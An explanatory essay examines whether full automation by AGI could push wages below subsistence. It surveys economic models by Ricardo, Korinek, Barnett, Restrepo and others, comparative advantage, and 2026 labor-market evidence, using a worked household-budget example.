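# Could a future economy make most people economically unnecessary and leave them at risk of starvation?

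## What is the claim, and what would have to happen for people to starve?

Most households live mainly on wages. They can do so as long as employers have tasks that people can do more cheaply than machines, and employers have had such tasks throughout two centuries of mechanization. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI and robotics that can substitute for people in all work, including physical work, might change this. If machines could do every paid job at or below the cost of a person, wages might fall below the price of food and shelter, and people with no other income might starve.

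The question combines two claims, one about wages and one about hunger. The writers who argue the first in most detail mostly do not argue the second. Low wages would lead to starvation only after several further steps, any of which might not happen.

### One household's budget

Suppose a woman lives alone and earns $3,000 a month working in a warehouse. Her savings bring in another $40 a month. The cheapest food, room, heating and clothing that would keep her alive cost $900 a month, which is her subsistence wage.

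The warehouse pays her $3,000 a month because, in a competitive market, a wage tends toward the worker's marginal product, the extra output an employer gets from one more unit of work. If she added $3,000 a month but earned only $2,000, a rival could profit by hiring her away, and if she earned $4,000, the warehouse would lose money on her.

Now suppose that a robot can do her job for $2,000 a month, counting purchase, power and repairs. No employer has a reason to pay a person more than that for the same work, so her wage can't exceed the robot's cost. She can look for a job that robots do badly, as displaced workers have long done, but under full automation there is no such job. If the robot's cost then falls to $700, she can earn at most $700. With her $40 she has $740, which is $160 less than she needs to stay alive.

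Several things could close that gap. The robot is capital, an asset that yields income to its owner, so she would be safe if she owned enough of the company that rents it out. The state or a charity could give her a transfer, which is income or goods given without work in return. The price of her necessities could fall to $740. She might also grow food or build shelter herself, if she had the land.

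Economists often discuss automation in terms of the labor share, the fraction of national income that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits. The capital share goes to the owners of assets. Neither share shows whether a worker can afford food. If an economy produces 100 units and workers get 60 percent, they have 60 units. If output then grows tenfold and their share drops to 10 percent, they have 100. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that industrialized countries are now in a milder version of this position, where further automation would lower the labor share but raise average wages. According to the paper, wages in some sectors could still fall while the average rises. The people at risk of hunger would be workers in those sectors.

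### Five conditions for one person

A compact statement of the problem comes from the economists Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*. In their model a person perishes if

T + w < c₀

where w is what she could earn by working as much as she possibly can, T is all her other income, and c₀ is the cost of subsistence. They call the boundary the Malthusian frontier, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population growth keeps living standards close to bare survival. For the warehouse worker the sum is 40 + 700 < 900.

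The model combines dividends and government benefits in T, although they can fail for very different reasons, and it omits what a household produces for itself. Separating dividends from benefits and adding household production gives five conditions, all of which must hold for the same person at the same time.

| Condition | In the example | The question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Her wage is below subsistence | She can earn at most $700 and needs $900 | Could wages fall below the cost of staying alive? |
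| Her assets yield too little | Her savings bring in $40 | Could people live on what they own? |
| No adequate transfer reaches her | Nobody gives her the missing $160 | Would governments provide for people whose work they do not need? What would happen to people in countries that own few machines? |
| Necessities cost more than she has | Food, a room and heat do not fall to $740 | Would food, land and energy become cheap or too expensive? |
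| She cannot produce or barter for what she lacks | She has no land, tools or trading partners | Could people still live by trading with machines or with one another? |

The rows are connected, so it would be a mistake to put odds on each one, multiply them and take comfort in the small result. Machines that push wages down might also push up the price of land. A government that relies on taxing wages would lose revenue just as more people needed benefits, a worry Korinek raises in a talk published as *The economics of transformative AI*. But the connections can also help her. An economy with enough robots to make her redundant would probably be very rich, and $160 a month might be a trivial sum for it.

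Whether people starve also depends on when help arrives. Savings can get a household through a bad year, but people who have already run out of food can't wait six months for a benefit.

### Unemployment, low wages and starvation

Arguments about automation often confuse unemployment, wages below subsistence, and starvation. Unemployment means that a person wants work at the going wage and cannot find it. In a rich country an unemployed person usually eats, because benefits, relatives or savings pay for food. Wages can also fall below subsistence without any unemployment. A warehouse worker could have a full-time job at $700 a month and still be unable to live on it. Whether a person starves depends on their whole budget, so a retired person with a good pension is in no danger despite earning no wages.

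This distinction answers a common objection, that people who fear automation commit the "lump-of-labor fallacy" of assuming a fixed number of jobs. Korinek and Juelfs agree that this is a fallacy, since wages can fall until employers find a use for everyone who wants work. They are concerned about what those jobs would pay.

Another reply is that firms need customers, so an economy that stopped paying people would collapse before anyone starved. This need protects workers less than it first seems to, because the buyers don't have to be people living on wages. Owners can spend their profits, governments can spend taxes, and firms can buy machines to build more machines. Korinek and Juelfs see no economic law that rules out an economy in which all output goes into investment and data centers replace farms.

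### What economic redundancy means

Korinek and Juelfs define economic redundancy as the state in which a machine can do a person's work for less than it costs to keep that person alive. This is a stronger condition than machines being able to do the work, since a robot that could replace any worker for a billion dollars would not change anyone's wage.

They give a strong version and a weak one. Let F(ℓ, m) be the output that an economy gets from an amount of labor ℓ and a quantity of machines m, with machines measured so that one unit costs 1 to use. Labor is strongly redundant if, for any amount of labor, there is some extra quantity of machines Δm such that

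F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m) and Δm < c₀ℓ

In words, employers could replace every worker with additional machines and produce at least as much, and those machines would cost less than keeping the workers alive.

Labor is weakly redundant if its marginal product is below subsistence, F_ℓ(ℓ, m) < c₀. This can happen even when production still requires people. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which a worker has to press the machines' on-switch every morning. Production would stop without that worker, but a second one would add almost nothing. Millions of people could press the switch, so competition for the job would drive its wage down too. Even if there is some task that machines will never do, wages will hold up only if there is enough of that work for the number of people who want it.

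Weak redundancy also depends on how many people look for work. If a more generous welfare system let some of them stop looking, the rest might become scarce enough to earn a living wage again. Better machines may also lower the cost of subsistence, c₀, by making food and housing cheaper, and people become redundant only if wages fall faster than c₀ does.

The paper also estimates how long it might take, once machines can replace a worker, for the cost of doing so to fall to subsistence level. If the cost halves every two years, falling from an initial cost c_m to the subsistence cost c₀ takes 2 log₂(c_m/c₀) years. That is about 40 years if the initial cost is a billion dollars and subsistence is $1,000. The two-year halving time is an assumption taken from the history of computer chips, and robots may not follow it because they need motors and metal.

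### An old worry

The British economist David Ricardo reached a version of this idea in 1821. He had believed that labor-saving machinery was good for every class, but in a chapter he added that year to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he retracted that view and wrote that the same cause which raises a country's net revenue may "render the population redundant".

His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes to supporting workers. Each year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, and the capitalist keeps £2,000 as profit. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 from the necessities, which leaves £5,500 to employ workers the next year, down from £13,000. He is no poorer,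 but the fund that supports his workers has shrunk by more than half.

Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He thought that inventions arrive gradually, that the extra profit would become savings which employ people again, and that capital would go abroad if a country refused to mechanize. He also argued that a mechanized economy would still need some labor, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men", but this would no longer be true under full automation.

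He also considered a farmer who finds it better to feed horses with the food of fifty men. Senior's *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) generalized this: machinery can lower wages when it consumes things that laborers would have consumed, and consumes more of them than it produces. Few machines of the time fit that description, but computers seem to fit it better, since they need land and electricity, though not grain.

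Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, later compared workers to horses, predicting that people's role in production would shrink as that of horses had once tractors arrived. A year earlier, in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and job loss* (2016), he had warned that past experience was no longer a reliable guide, because machines were taking over mental as well as physical work. The horses' decline was slow. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a 1915 tractor sales booklet said farms would always keep some horses for light jobs, and in 1940 most farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. Engines eventually took over nearly all of the horses' work.

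The comparison with horses is a fair warning about wages, but it is much weaker as a forecast of starvation because people, unlike horses, can own shares, vote and claim pensions.

### An early danger and a late one

People could fall into destitution at two quite different times, for different reasons.

The early danger is that during the transition some people lose their livelihood before any other income reaches them, even though output is growing and food may be getting cheaper. Britain's handloom weavers are the standard case. They gained at first, when mechanical spinning made yarn cheap, but then factory looms took over their trade and their wages collapsed, as Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) recounts. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of the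 country's largest industries, and think this is probably what changed Ricardo's mind. The same thing could happen today without any shortage of goods. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts enormous wealth but concedes that even material comfort could be in doubt if the transition disempowers much of the world's population.

In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in January 2026, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, describes a danger that would come late, after the economy has grown. He expects that things may go well for a long time, with nearly every good and service getting cheaper and people living in comfort beside a growing machine economy. After the economy has doubled enough times, some basic resource, perhaps land or power, would become scarce again, and people would have to bid for it against machines that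 can use it far more profitably. An income that was generous at the start might no longer buy the food grown on one field.

The early and late cases call for different protection, as the warehouse worker's budget shows. In the early case she is $160 short in a rich society, and a modest transfer saves her. In the late case the $900 starts to rise, and a payment fixed in dollars falls further behind each year. She would need a claim on land or energy, or an income that rises with their price. The early danger has precedents, but the late one deserves much less confidence because it rests on projecting growth toward physical limits that nobody has come near.

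### Who expects what

One group expects wages to fall too low to live on but most people to be fine. Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts the chance of wages crashing below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He is not arguing that people will starve, because dividends, welfare and charity could support them. Korinek and Juelfs say machines would be so productive that sharing their output should be easy in principle, but they expect "mass misery" if nobody arranges it.

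Others doubt that anyone would reliably arrange it. They fear gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as machines replace them in running all three, without any sudden takeover. One of them, Duvenaud, told 80,000 Hours that states have treated people well because they needed them.

A third group expects wages to hold up. Some think people will keep enough tasks that only they can do. Others argue that labor could earn a good deal even with very few such tasks left. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents a model in which labor income need not vanish as the share of tasks that require people shrinks toward zero, provided technology makes people productive enough in the remaining tasks or they have enough capital to work with. One host of the economics podcast Justified Posteriors stayed agnostic after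 discussing a similar model, but thought real wages could rise even as labor's share of income collapsed, if people still traded in services that customers want from a human.

### The distance to full automation in October 2026

In October 2026 no set of machines could do all paid work, at any price. AI systems could carry out long stretches of programming, writing and analysis, usually with a person directing or checking them, but people still did nearly all of the world's nursing, plumbing, cooking and building, which full automation would have to include. Forecasts of when machines might match people differ by decades. Korinek and Juelfs collected several in a 2022 paper: the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029, a survey by the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a median of 2040, and a broader survey of AI researchers gave a 50% chance that people would be technologically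 redundant by the early 2060s. These forecasts are old for this field (the paper's example of an impressive text generator is GPT-3, from 2020), and they do not all predict the same thing. A computer could reach human-level intelligence years before there is a robot that can fix a leaking pipe for less than a plumber needs to live on.

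## Could wages fall below the cost of staying alive?

The warehouse worker's wage fell below subsistence because a robot could do her job for $700 a month. But robots that can do any job might not become that cheap, because they would be so valuable. If a robot can add $3,000 a month to output somewhere else, its owner has no reason to rent it to a warehouse for $700. The economist Trammell makes the same point about electricity in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, arguing that if a kilowatt-hour can do a person's job, it can produce a lot of valuable goods, so power companies can charge a lot for it.

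He writes that almost any economic model implies that full automation would greatly raise output and greatly reduce the share of it paid to workers, so wages could rise or fall. Which happens depends on how much one more worker, human or machine, adds to output when there are already a great many.

### Too many workers for the land

Matthew Barnett's argument that wages could fall below subsistence, in his essay for Epoch AI, starts from a standard formula for what an economy produces:

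Y = A L^a K^b W^c

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labor, and K is capital such as factories, tools and roads. W stands for land, or for any other fixed factor, meaning an input that investment cannot multiply. The exponents are positive and add up to 1, so a second Earth with the same people, equipment and land would double output. The wage is labor's marginal product, which is the derivative of output with respect to labor:

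w = a A L^(a−1) K^b W^c

Since a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so adding workers lowers the wage unless something else grows too. More capital or better technology raises the wage. An AI system that can do any job counts as labor in this formula, so a billion such systems would affect wages just as a billion new job seekers would.

Barnett thinks wages could be squeezed early, because AI workers may multiply much faster than the equipment they work with. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railroad network would require enormous planning and slow permitting. As a rough illustration, suppose a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, so that workers receive 60 percent of income, owners of capital 30 percent and landowners 10 percent. If AI makes the labor force 1,000 times larger while capital grows only tenfold, the wage is multiplied by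 1,000^(−0.4) × 10^0.3 = 0.126, which cuts it to about an eighth. A would have to rise eightfold to offset this.

Barnett concedes that this version is imprecise, since AI could also build railroads and do research. If capital also grows 1,000-fold while the amount of land stays the same, the wage changes by a factor of 1,000^(−0.1), or about one half. Technology would then have to double to restore the wage. That is a small increase compared with a thousandfold expansion, and Barnett finds it plausible that innovation would keep up for many years. It did so after the Industrial Revolution, when technology began to improve faster than the population grew, and wages rose above subsistence and stayed there.

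He is pessimistic about what happens when innovation runs out. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would, over 30,000 years, multiply A by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so progress has to slow eventually. With a tenth of income going to land, wages hold steady only if A grows at least a tenth as fast as labor and capital. Once research can no longer raise A that fast, adding more AI workers lowers the wage.

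If all workers were human, starvation would eventually stop wages from falling, because it would shrink the labor force and push wages back up to subsistence. AI workers remove that floor, because owners would keep adding them as long as each one earned more than its energy cost, which might be far less than the cost of feeding a person.

### How much growth would it take?

The median full-time worker in the United States earns about $60,000 a year, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data cited in *What is Work For?* (2026). If the $1,000 that Korinek and Juelfs use for subsistence covers a year, the median wage would have to fall 60-fold to reach it. With land's exponent at 0.1, and if everything except land grows in proportion, everything else would have to grow by a factor of 60^10, or about 6 × 10^17, for wages to fall that far.

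This number depends heavily on two choices, one of which is the cost of subsistence. If subsistence costs $900 a month, the warehouse worker's wage only has to fall from $3,000 to $900, which would take an expansion of about 170,000 times.

The other is how easily the economy can manage without more land. In Barnett's formula, landowners receive the same share of income however scarce land becomes, because producers can always get by with a little less land and a little more of something else. If land is harder to replace, its share grows as it gets scarcer, and the wage falls sooner. Economists measure how easily land can be replaced with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in Barnett's formula. If it is 0.5 instead, and land again starts with a tenth of income, then when labor and capital grow n-fold together, output becomes 1/(0.9/n + 0.1) times its old level and can never rise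 more than tenfold. The wage falls by a factor of (0.9 + 0.1n)^2, so labor and capital now need to grow only 68-fold for the wage to fall 60-fold.

The table gives the number of times the labor force, AI workers included, would have to multiply in each case if technology stood still.

| Fall in the wage | Capital keeps pace, land easy to replace | Capital grows only tenfold, land easy to replace | Capital keeps pace, land hard to replace |
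|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 to $1,000 a year | 6 × 10^17 | 160,000 | 68 |
| $3,000 to $900 a month | 170,000 | 110 | 9 |

An elasticity of 0.5 is only an example, and nobody can observe how an economy run by machines would economize on land. But the range in each row is so wide that the formula can't show whether the danger is centuries away or would arrive soon after full automation.

Barnett guesses that the chance of wages crashing below subsistence is roughly 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. His argument informs these figures, but he didn't calculate them. He allows for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer to hire people, and a period in which people don't trust AI systems to govern or manage. He considers the first figure somewhat low because it reflects his tentative hope that new technology will make human labor more productive for a while.

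### Wages as the value of saved compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) reaches a much more optimistic result, at least for wages as a whole. In his model, compute (the computing power that AI systems run on) can do every kind of work, including physical work if it is combined with enough energy and machinery. Some jobs take far more compute than others. The economy's supply of compute is limited at any moment but grows without end.

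Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as feeding people, producing energy and advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, without its price soaring. He suggests hospitality, crafts and literature as examples, and says academic economics may be another. As compute accumulates, firms automate all of the bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back the whole economy. They may leave some supplementary work to people because they have better uses for the compute.

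A person's wage then equals the value of the compute she saves. Suppose replicating the warehouse worker's labor takes 50 units of compute a month, and one more unit produces $70 of goods elsewhere. Employing her frees 50 units, so competition among employers sets her wage at $3,500 a month. People in supplementary jobs that nobody has automated earn less than the value of the compute that could replace them, because otherwise somebody would automate their jobs.

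Better software does not necessarily lower her wage. If new algorithms halve the compute that every job takes, her work saves 25 units instead of 50, but each unit now produces twice as much, so her wage stays the same. If they halve the compute for warehouse work alone, her wage drops unless she can move to a job that takes more compute to automate.

The labor share still goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs roughly 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, and that the economy might eventually have computers capable of 10^54. Ten billion brains at the top of that range would total only 10^28, so nearly all income would go to the owners of the compute.

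Yet total wages never fall below their level before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines moving a small, representative group of workers to a zone without AGI, where they work as people did before and produce as much as they used to. If they produced more there than they add to the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already arranges work so that no such move can raise output. So these workers must add at least as much to the AGI economy as they produced before AGI, and in a competitive market their wages equal what they add.

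That guarantee covers the total, not each person. If compute is plentiful but automation has to wait for better algorithms, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when software becomes able to do the last task her skill was good for. Workers whose tasks can't be automated yet may earn large premiums in the meantime. If the algorithms already exist but compute is scarce, pay adjusts gradually.

### Why the two models disagree

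Most of the disagreement comes from how the models treat land. Setting c to 0 and b to 0.4 removes land from Barnett's formula, and a thousandfold increase in labor and capital then leaves the wage unchanged. Restrepo's model behaves the same way. After firms have automated the bottlenecks, each extra unit of compute adds the same amount to output, however many units there are. A fixed factor such as land would make that amount shrink as compute accumulated, and would lower the pay of everyone whose work compute can replace.

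The argument about the zone without AGI then fails too, as Restrepo himself points out. People who wanted to live and work as before would have to bid against the AGI economy for farmland and energy. He gives two reasons to think the harm would be limited. AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and even if it did not, the combined income from wages and land would still rise. He writes that people would not be worse off collectively, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor." This is true of humanity as a whole, but a tenant who owns no land would get none of the income from it.

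Wages could also fall because workers need tools, and the owners of capital might prefer to invest in something else. Trammell describes an economy that can produce goods either with machines alone or with people and equipment together. If the machines that work alone improve much faster than the equipment people use, owners move their money into those machines. People are left with fewer and fewer tools, and their wages fall toward zero even though land is not scarce. If the tools for people improve as quickly, wages rise. Restrepo assumes that people need nothing scarce except their own skills, so the proof does not cover this possibility. It also does not cover Barnett's early squeeze, because factories and railroads are scarce until somebody builds them.

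Trammell thinks the drag from land is weak at present, because only a small share of output pays for natural resources, and he treats an economy without this drag as a reasonable approximation for conditions not too far from today's. This is a good reason to doubt that a shortage of land would push wages down sharply as soon as machines could do everything. It is a much weaker guide to an economy thousands of times larger, where land might take a far bigger share of output. Based on the numbers in the table, the nearer danger seems to be a period in which AI workers multiply but buildings, equipment and power lines don't. That period might end within years or decades, but households would still need food while it lasted.

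### The road to full automation

Both models mainly describe where an economy ends up. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies how it gets there. The paper divides all human work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much compute a machine would need to perform them. In the model, machines can do the easy tasks first and then ever harder ones. Producing anything takes some of every task, so the tasks that only people can do limit how much the economy can produce.

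Automation has two opposite effects on wages here. It raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds displaced workers into fewer tasks. Wages rise at first and stay high as long as people are scarcer than machines. Saving helps because it pays for more machines, which makes people relatively scarcer. But if automation outpaces saving, eventually so few tasks are left that some people must go back to doing work that machines can do. From then on, everyone earns only what a machine earns for its owner. This can happen before machines can do every task.

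Wages can switch abruptly from rising to falling. In one of their examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labor, and the tasks are very poor substitutes for one another. Total wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. Wages then fall by about 85 percent before machines can do 91 percent.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. The 20-year and five-year timings come from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave for AGI in May 2023.

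| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after five years | Collapse after about three years |
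| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

With the values chosen for these simulations, the wage "collapse" is a fall from about 1.4 units to 0.5 after full automation. The same proportional fall would leave the warehouse worker with about $1,070 a month, which still covers her $900, so "collapse" here does not mean starvation. But the final wage level deserves little weight. Trammell objects that it results from an arbitrary choice about which features of today's economy to hold constant when machines become perfect substitutes for workers, and that an equally reasonable choice could put it almost anywhere. He says he confirmed in discussion with Korinek that nothing in particular justifies the choice used in the simulations.

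Korinek and Suh also face the question that divides Barnett and Restrepo. When they add a factor in fixed supply that receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years and then fall, even under business as usual. After 25 years, people are no longer scarcer than machines. In the long run, the wage falls to the return on machines at which nobody wants to add more of them, which is 0.14 under the same assumptions about saving and wear. If the warehouse worker's pay fell in the same proportion, from $1,070 to about $300, she could not live on it.

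When they let machines do research instead, technology improves faster and faster and wages eventually rise without limit, although labor's share of income keeps shrinking. Korinek and Suh expect that both forces would operate and that fixed factors would become a bottleneck in the end. They don't model the two together, so they can't say how high wages might climb before then, or for how long.

In another version, workers differ in the hardest tasks they can do. As machines pass one worker after another, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more, and everyone else earns what a machine earns. So the average wage could look healthy for a long time.

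A government could hold wages up by slowing automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, a planner who wants wages to grow as fast as possible would start slowing it around year 14, and wages would then keep rising. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost all of the output it could have produced.

### Would customers pay for a human?

Everything so far assumes that buyers care only about the product. If they want a person to provide it, a machine can't fully replace that person at any price. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* gives the example of live music. Player pianos have existed for about a century, and anyone can listen to a recording of Johnny Cash, but bars in almost every American town still pay bands, even terrible ones, to play. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that as automated goods become cheap, people will spend more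 of their income in a "relational sector" where the human provider is part of what they are buying. He compares this to the shift that moved 40 percent of American workers off the farms.

Even a little of this spending might keep people above subsistence. In the earlier example, the economy's output grows from 100 units to 1,000, and workers start with 60. If buyers spend only 2 percent of the 1,000 units on human work, workers earn 20 units, a third of what they had. With an average share of that, the warehouse worker would get $1,000 a month, enough to live on if food and rent cost no more than before. But a few performers and therapists might earn most of the money, and a person whom no customer prefers to a machine would earn none of it.

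Korinek and Juelfs call these nostalgic jobs and say they depend on three things. Customers must be able to tell people from machines. They must also keep preferring people even when machines do better work, which might be hard to defend if human judges make more mistakes or human drivers kill more pedestrians. And people must have enough income, from wages or from what they own, to pay one another. Restrepo is skeptical about the preference for people. He imagines an AI therapist that knows a patient perfectly, is available at any hour and never tires, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human.

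The experiment in *Creative destruction* (October 2026) offers some evidence for his view. Amateurs and professionals designed games that competed with fully AI-made games in an experimental market. The AI's games did better than both groups' games, even when consumers knew how much human involvement each game had. Consumers were not willing to pay more when a label said that a person had made the game, or when they were told that the money would go to that person. The human designers had expected to outsell the AI and changed their minds only after seeing it at work.

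People enjoy a game without meeting its maker, so the result counts against hopes for "human-made" labels on goods more than against hopes for live music, nursing or teaching. A customer at a bar with a live band pays partly for the band's presence. The case for human service is strongest where the buyer and the worker are in the same room, but even there, somebody has to be rich and interested enough to hire very large numbers of people.

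### Pay and jobs in 2026

The most detailed recent evidence on AI and employment comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use these records to track millions of workers through June 2026 and find no sign of widespread job displacement. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept up with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. This gap has widened steadily since the economists first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, older workers' employment in the same occupations stayed fairly stable or grew.

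Critics disputed the finding about young workers as soon as it came out (Fortune, 2026), but SIEPR notes that other researchers have since found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain. A review published by Brookings describes research on the subject as "still in the first inning."

The studies of wages and the labor share that Korinek and Juelfs collected in 2022 cover a longer period but predate today's AI systems. Karabarbounis and Neiman documented in 2014 that the labor share had been falling in most countries. Autor found in 2019 that real wages had stagnated or declined for large groups of American workers, especially those with less education, and in 2021 Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed most of the declines to automation. So machines can lower the pay of particular groups for decades while an economy grows. But Barnett's argument requires pay to fall for people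 in general, and to keep falling until it no longer buys food and shelter.

None of this brings American wages close to subsistence. The median salary of $60,000 is more than five times the $10,800 the warehouse worker needs each year to stay alive, and the 19 percent gap measures how many young people have certain jobs, not whether their pay would keep them fed. But healthy wages are weak evidence about full automation. Wages also rise at first in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, so a worker who looked only at her pay during those years could not tell that scenario from business as usual.

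## Could people still live by trading with machines or with one another?

A common objection to forecasts like Barnett's is that people could still earn a living even if machines were better than them at everything. It relies on Ricardo's 1817 principle of comparative advantage, which explains how two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing every good.

### Meals and shirts

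Suppose a woman with a small farm can produce either 4 meals or 2 shirts in a day, and needs 3 meals a day to live. A machine can produce either 100 meals or 10 shirts in a day. To make one more shirt, she has to give up 2 meals, while the machine's owner has to give up 10. Economists call the meals given up the opportunity cost of the shirt, and the producer with the lower opportunity cost has the comparative advantage. So the woman has a comparative advantage in shirts, even though the machine can make five times as many.

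If they trade at 5 meals per shirt, she can spend the day making 2 shirts and sell them for 10 meals, instead of growing only 4 meals herself. The owner also gains, because making those shirts would have used machine time worth 20 meals. Any price between 2 and 10 meals per shirt leaves both better off.

Now suppose that engineers improve the machine until it can make 80 shirts a day, and that the woman loses her farm. She still has a strip of garden, where a full day's work yields 1 meal. She gives up half a meal for each shirt she makes, while the machine's owner gives up 1.25 meals, so she is still better off making shirts to sell. But the owner won't pay her more than 1.25 meals for a shirt, because the machine could make it instead, so she can earn at most 2.5 meals a day. Trade more than doubles her income but still leaves her half a meal a day short of what she needs.

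If she had kept the farm, the better machine would not have made her starve. She could have grown her 4 meals and bought shirts from the machine's owner for 1.25 meals each, less than the 2 meals she would give up to make one herself. Voluntary trade can't leave a person worse off than she would be alone, so anyone who can feed herself alone is safe from starvation. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* says that both parties in Ricardo's model can live without trading, and contrasts this with a world in which the alternative to trading is death. Horses never chose to trade with their owners and could not opt out.

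### What would have to limit AI

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist and blogger Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task. He still thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs. His example is a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs one anyway, because his own time is worth more when spent on deals. Econlib, an economics website, applies similar reasoning to radiologists. They may keep the work of advising patients and judging whether to intervene, because the computing power needed for it could instead diagnose thousands of other scans.

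This argument can hold even if computers are cheap because, like the warehouse robot, they might earn more elsewhere. Suppose a computer costs 50 cents an hour to build and run, and can either earn $200 an hour designing drugs or do the work of a bookkeeper who charges $30 an hour. The bookkeeper keeps her job as long as there are too few computers to do all the drug research worth doing.

But if firms can build as many computers as they like, they will keep adding them until the most valuable research is already being done and the next computer earns much less than $200. Eventually, the most profitable use for another computer is bookkeeping, and the bookkeeper has to compete with a computer that costs 50 cents an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in something, but that work may not pay enough to feed her.

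Many readers took Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* to mean that comparative advantage guarantees good jobs no matter how capable AI becomes. When he reposted it two years later, he clarified that people could keep such jobs if something limits the total amount of AI but does not limit people. That limit could be a shortage of compute, or restrictions on the energy and land that data centers can use.

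A limit on AI would help people afford food only if it didn't also limit food production, which takes land and energy too. Suppose a field can either feed one person or hold enough solar panels and computers to do the work of ten, and there are no other costs. If firms can put computers on any field, a person's work is worth a tenth of a field's rent, but her food costs the whole rent. A shortage of fields would raise her wage and the price of her food in the same proportion, so she still couldn't afford to eat. A shortage of computer chips would help because it would make computing more expensive without raising the price of food. A rule that kept data centers off farmland would help for the same reason.

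Barnett argues in an essay for Epoch AI that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough calories. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks comparative advantage is enough to keep wages up, but it doesn't refute Smith's conditional claim. The two agree more than the titles of their pieces suggest. Smith now describes the economic danger as AI using so much land and energy that too little remains for people, and Barnett imagines computers pushing up the price of land until a person can't earn enough to eat. They differ mainly on whether anything will limit AI's use of these resources.

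Some evidence suggests that AI's growth could slow even without a law to limit it. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) report that annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but face the same physical limits. The response also cites an analysis of visual tasks that computers can already do, such as checking images. The analysis estimates that employing people for these tasks will remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year.

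*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes another possible limit. Moravec's paradox is that things people find effortless, such as moving around and handling objects, often take far more computation than mathematics and logic. The paper adds this difference to Restrepo's model and finds that people could keep essential physical work for a long time, but would keep it forever only if compute stopped growing or machines could never do the work.

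These limits could give people decades of decent wages. But slower progress in chips is a weak reason to think people will be safe permanently, because firms can still build more chips, and an economy where machines are too expensive to replace plumbers is not yet fully automated.

### Why people would not have a trade to themselves

A division of labor in which machines take some industries and leave the others to people, as comparative advantage seems to suggest, could limit economic growth. In the slides for *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo imagines AI making bread and people making wine. As compute grows, so does the supply of bread, but the supply of wine stays the same because the number of people doesn't grow. If the economy needs more of both goods to grow, AI will have to make wine too.

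The same thing would happen with meals and shirts. Suppose there are 1,000 people and a million of the original machines. If the people made all the shirts and the machines made all the food, together they would produce 100 million meals and 2,000 shirts a day. The owners would want more shirts and would switch some machines to making them.

Restrepo notes that this doesn't contradict Ricardo, whose original example implies only that at least one of the two countries specializes. If one country is large enough, it produces both goods and sets their relative price. People can specialize in shirts, but they can't charge more for a shirt than it costs to make one with machines.

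Being the small partner is not always bad. With the original machines, the price of a shirt would settle at 10 meals, so the woman would earn 20 meals a day instead of 10 at the earlier price. With the improved machines, the price would settle at 1.25 meals, and she would be back to earning 2.5 a day. Her income depends on how good machines are at her best trade compared with how good they are at producing food, and she can't control either.

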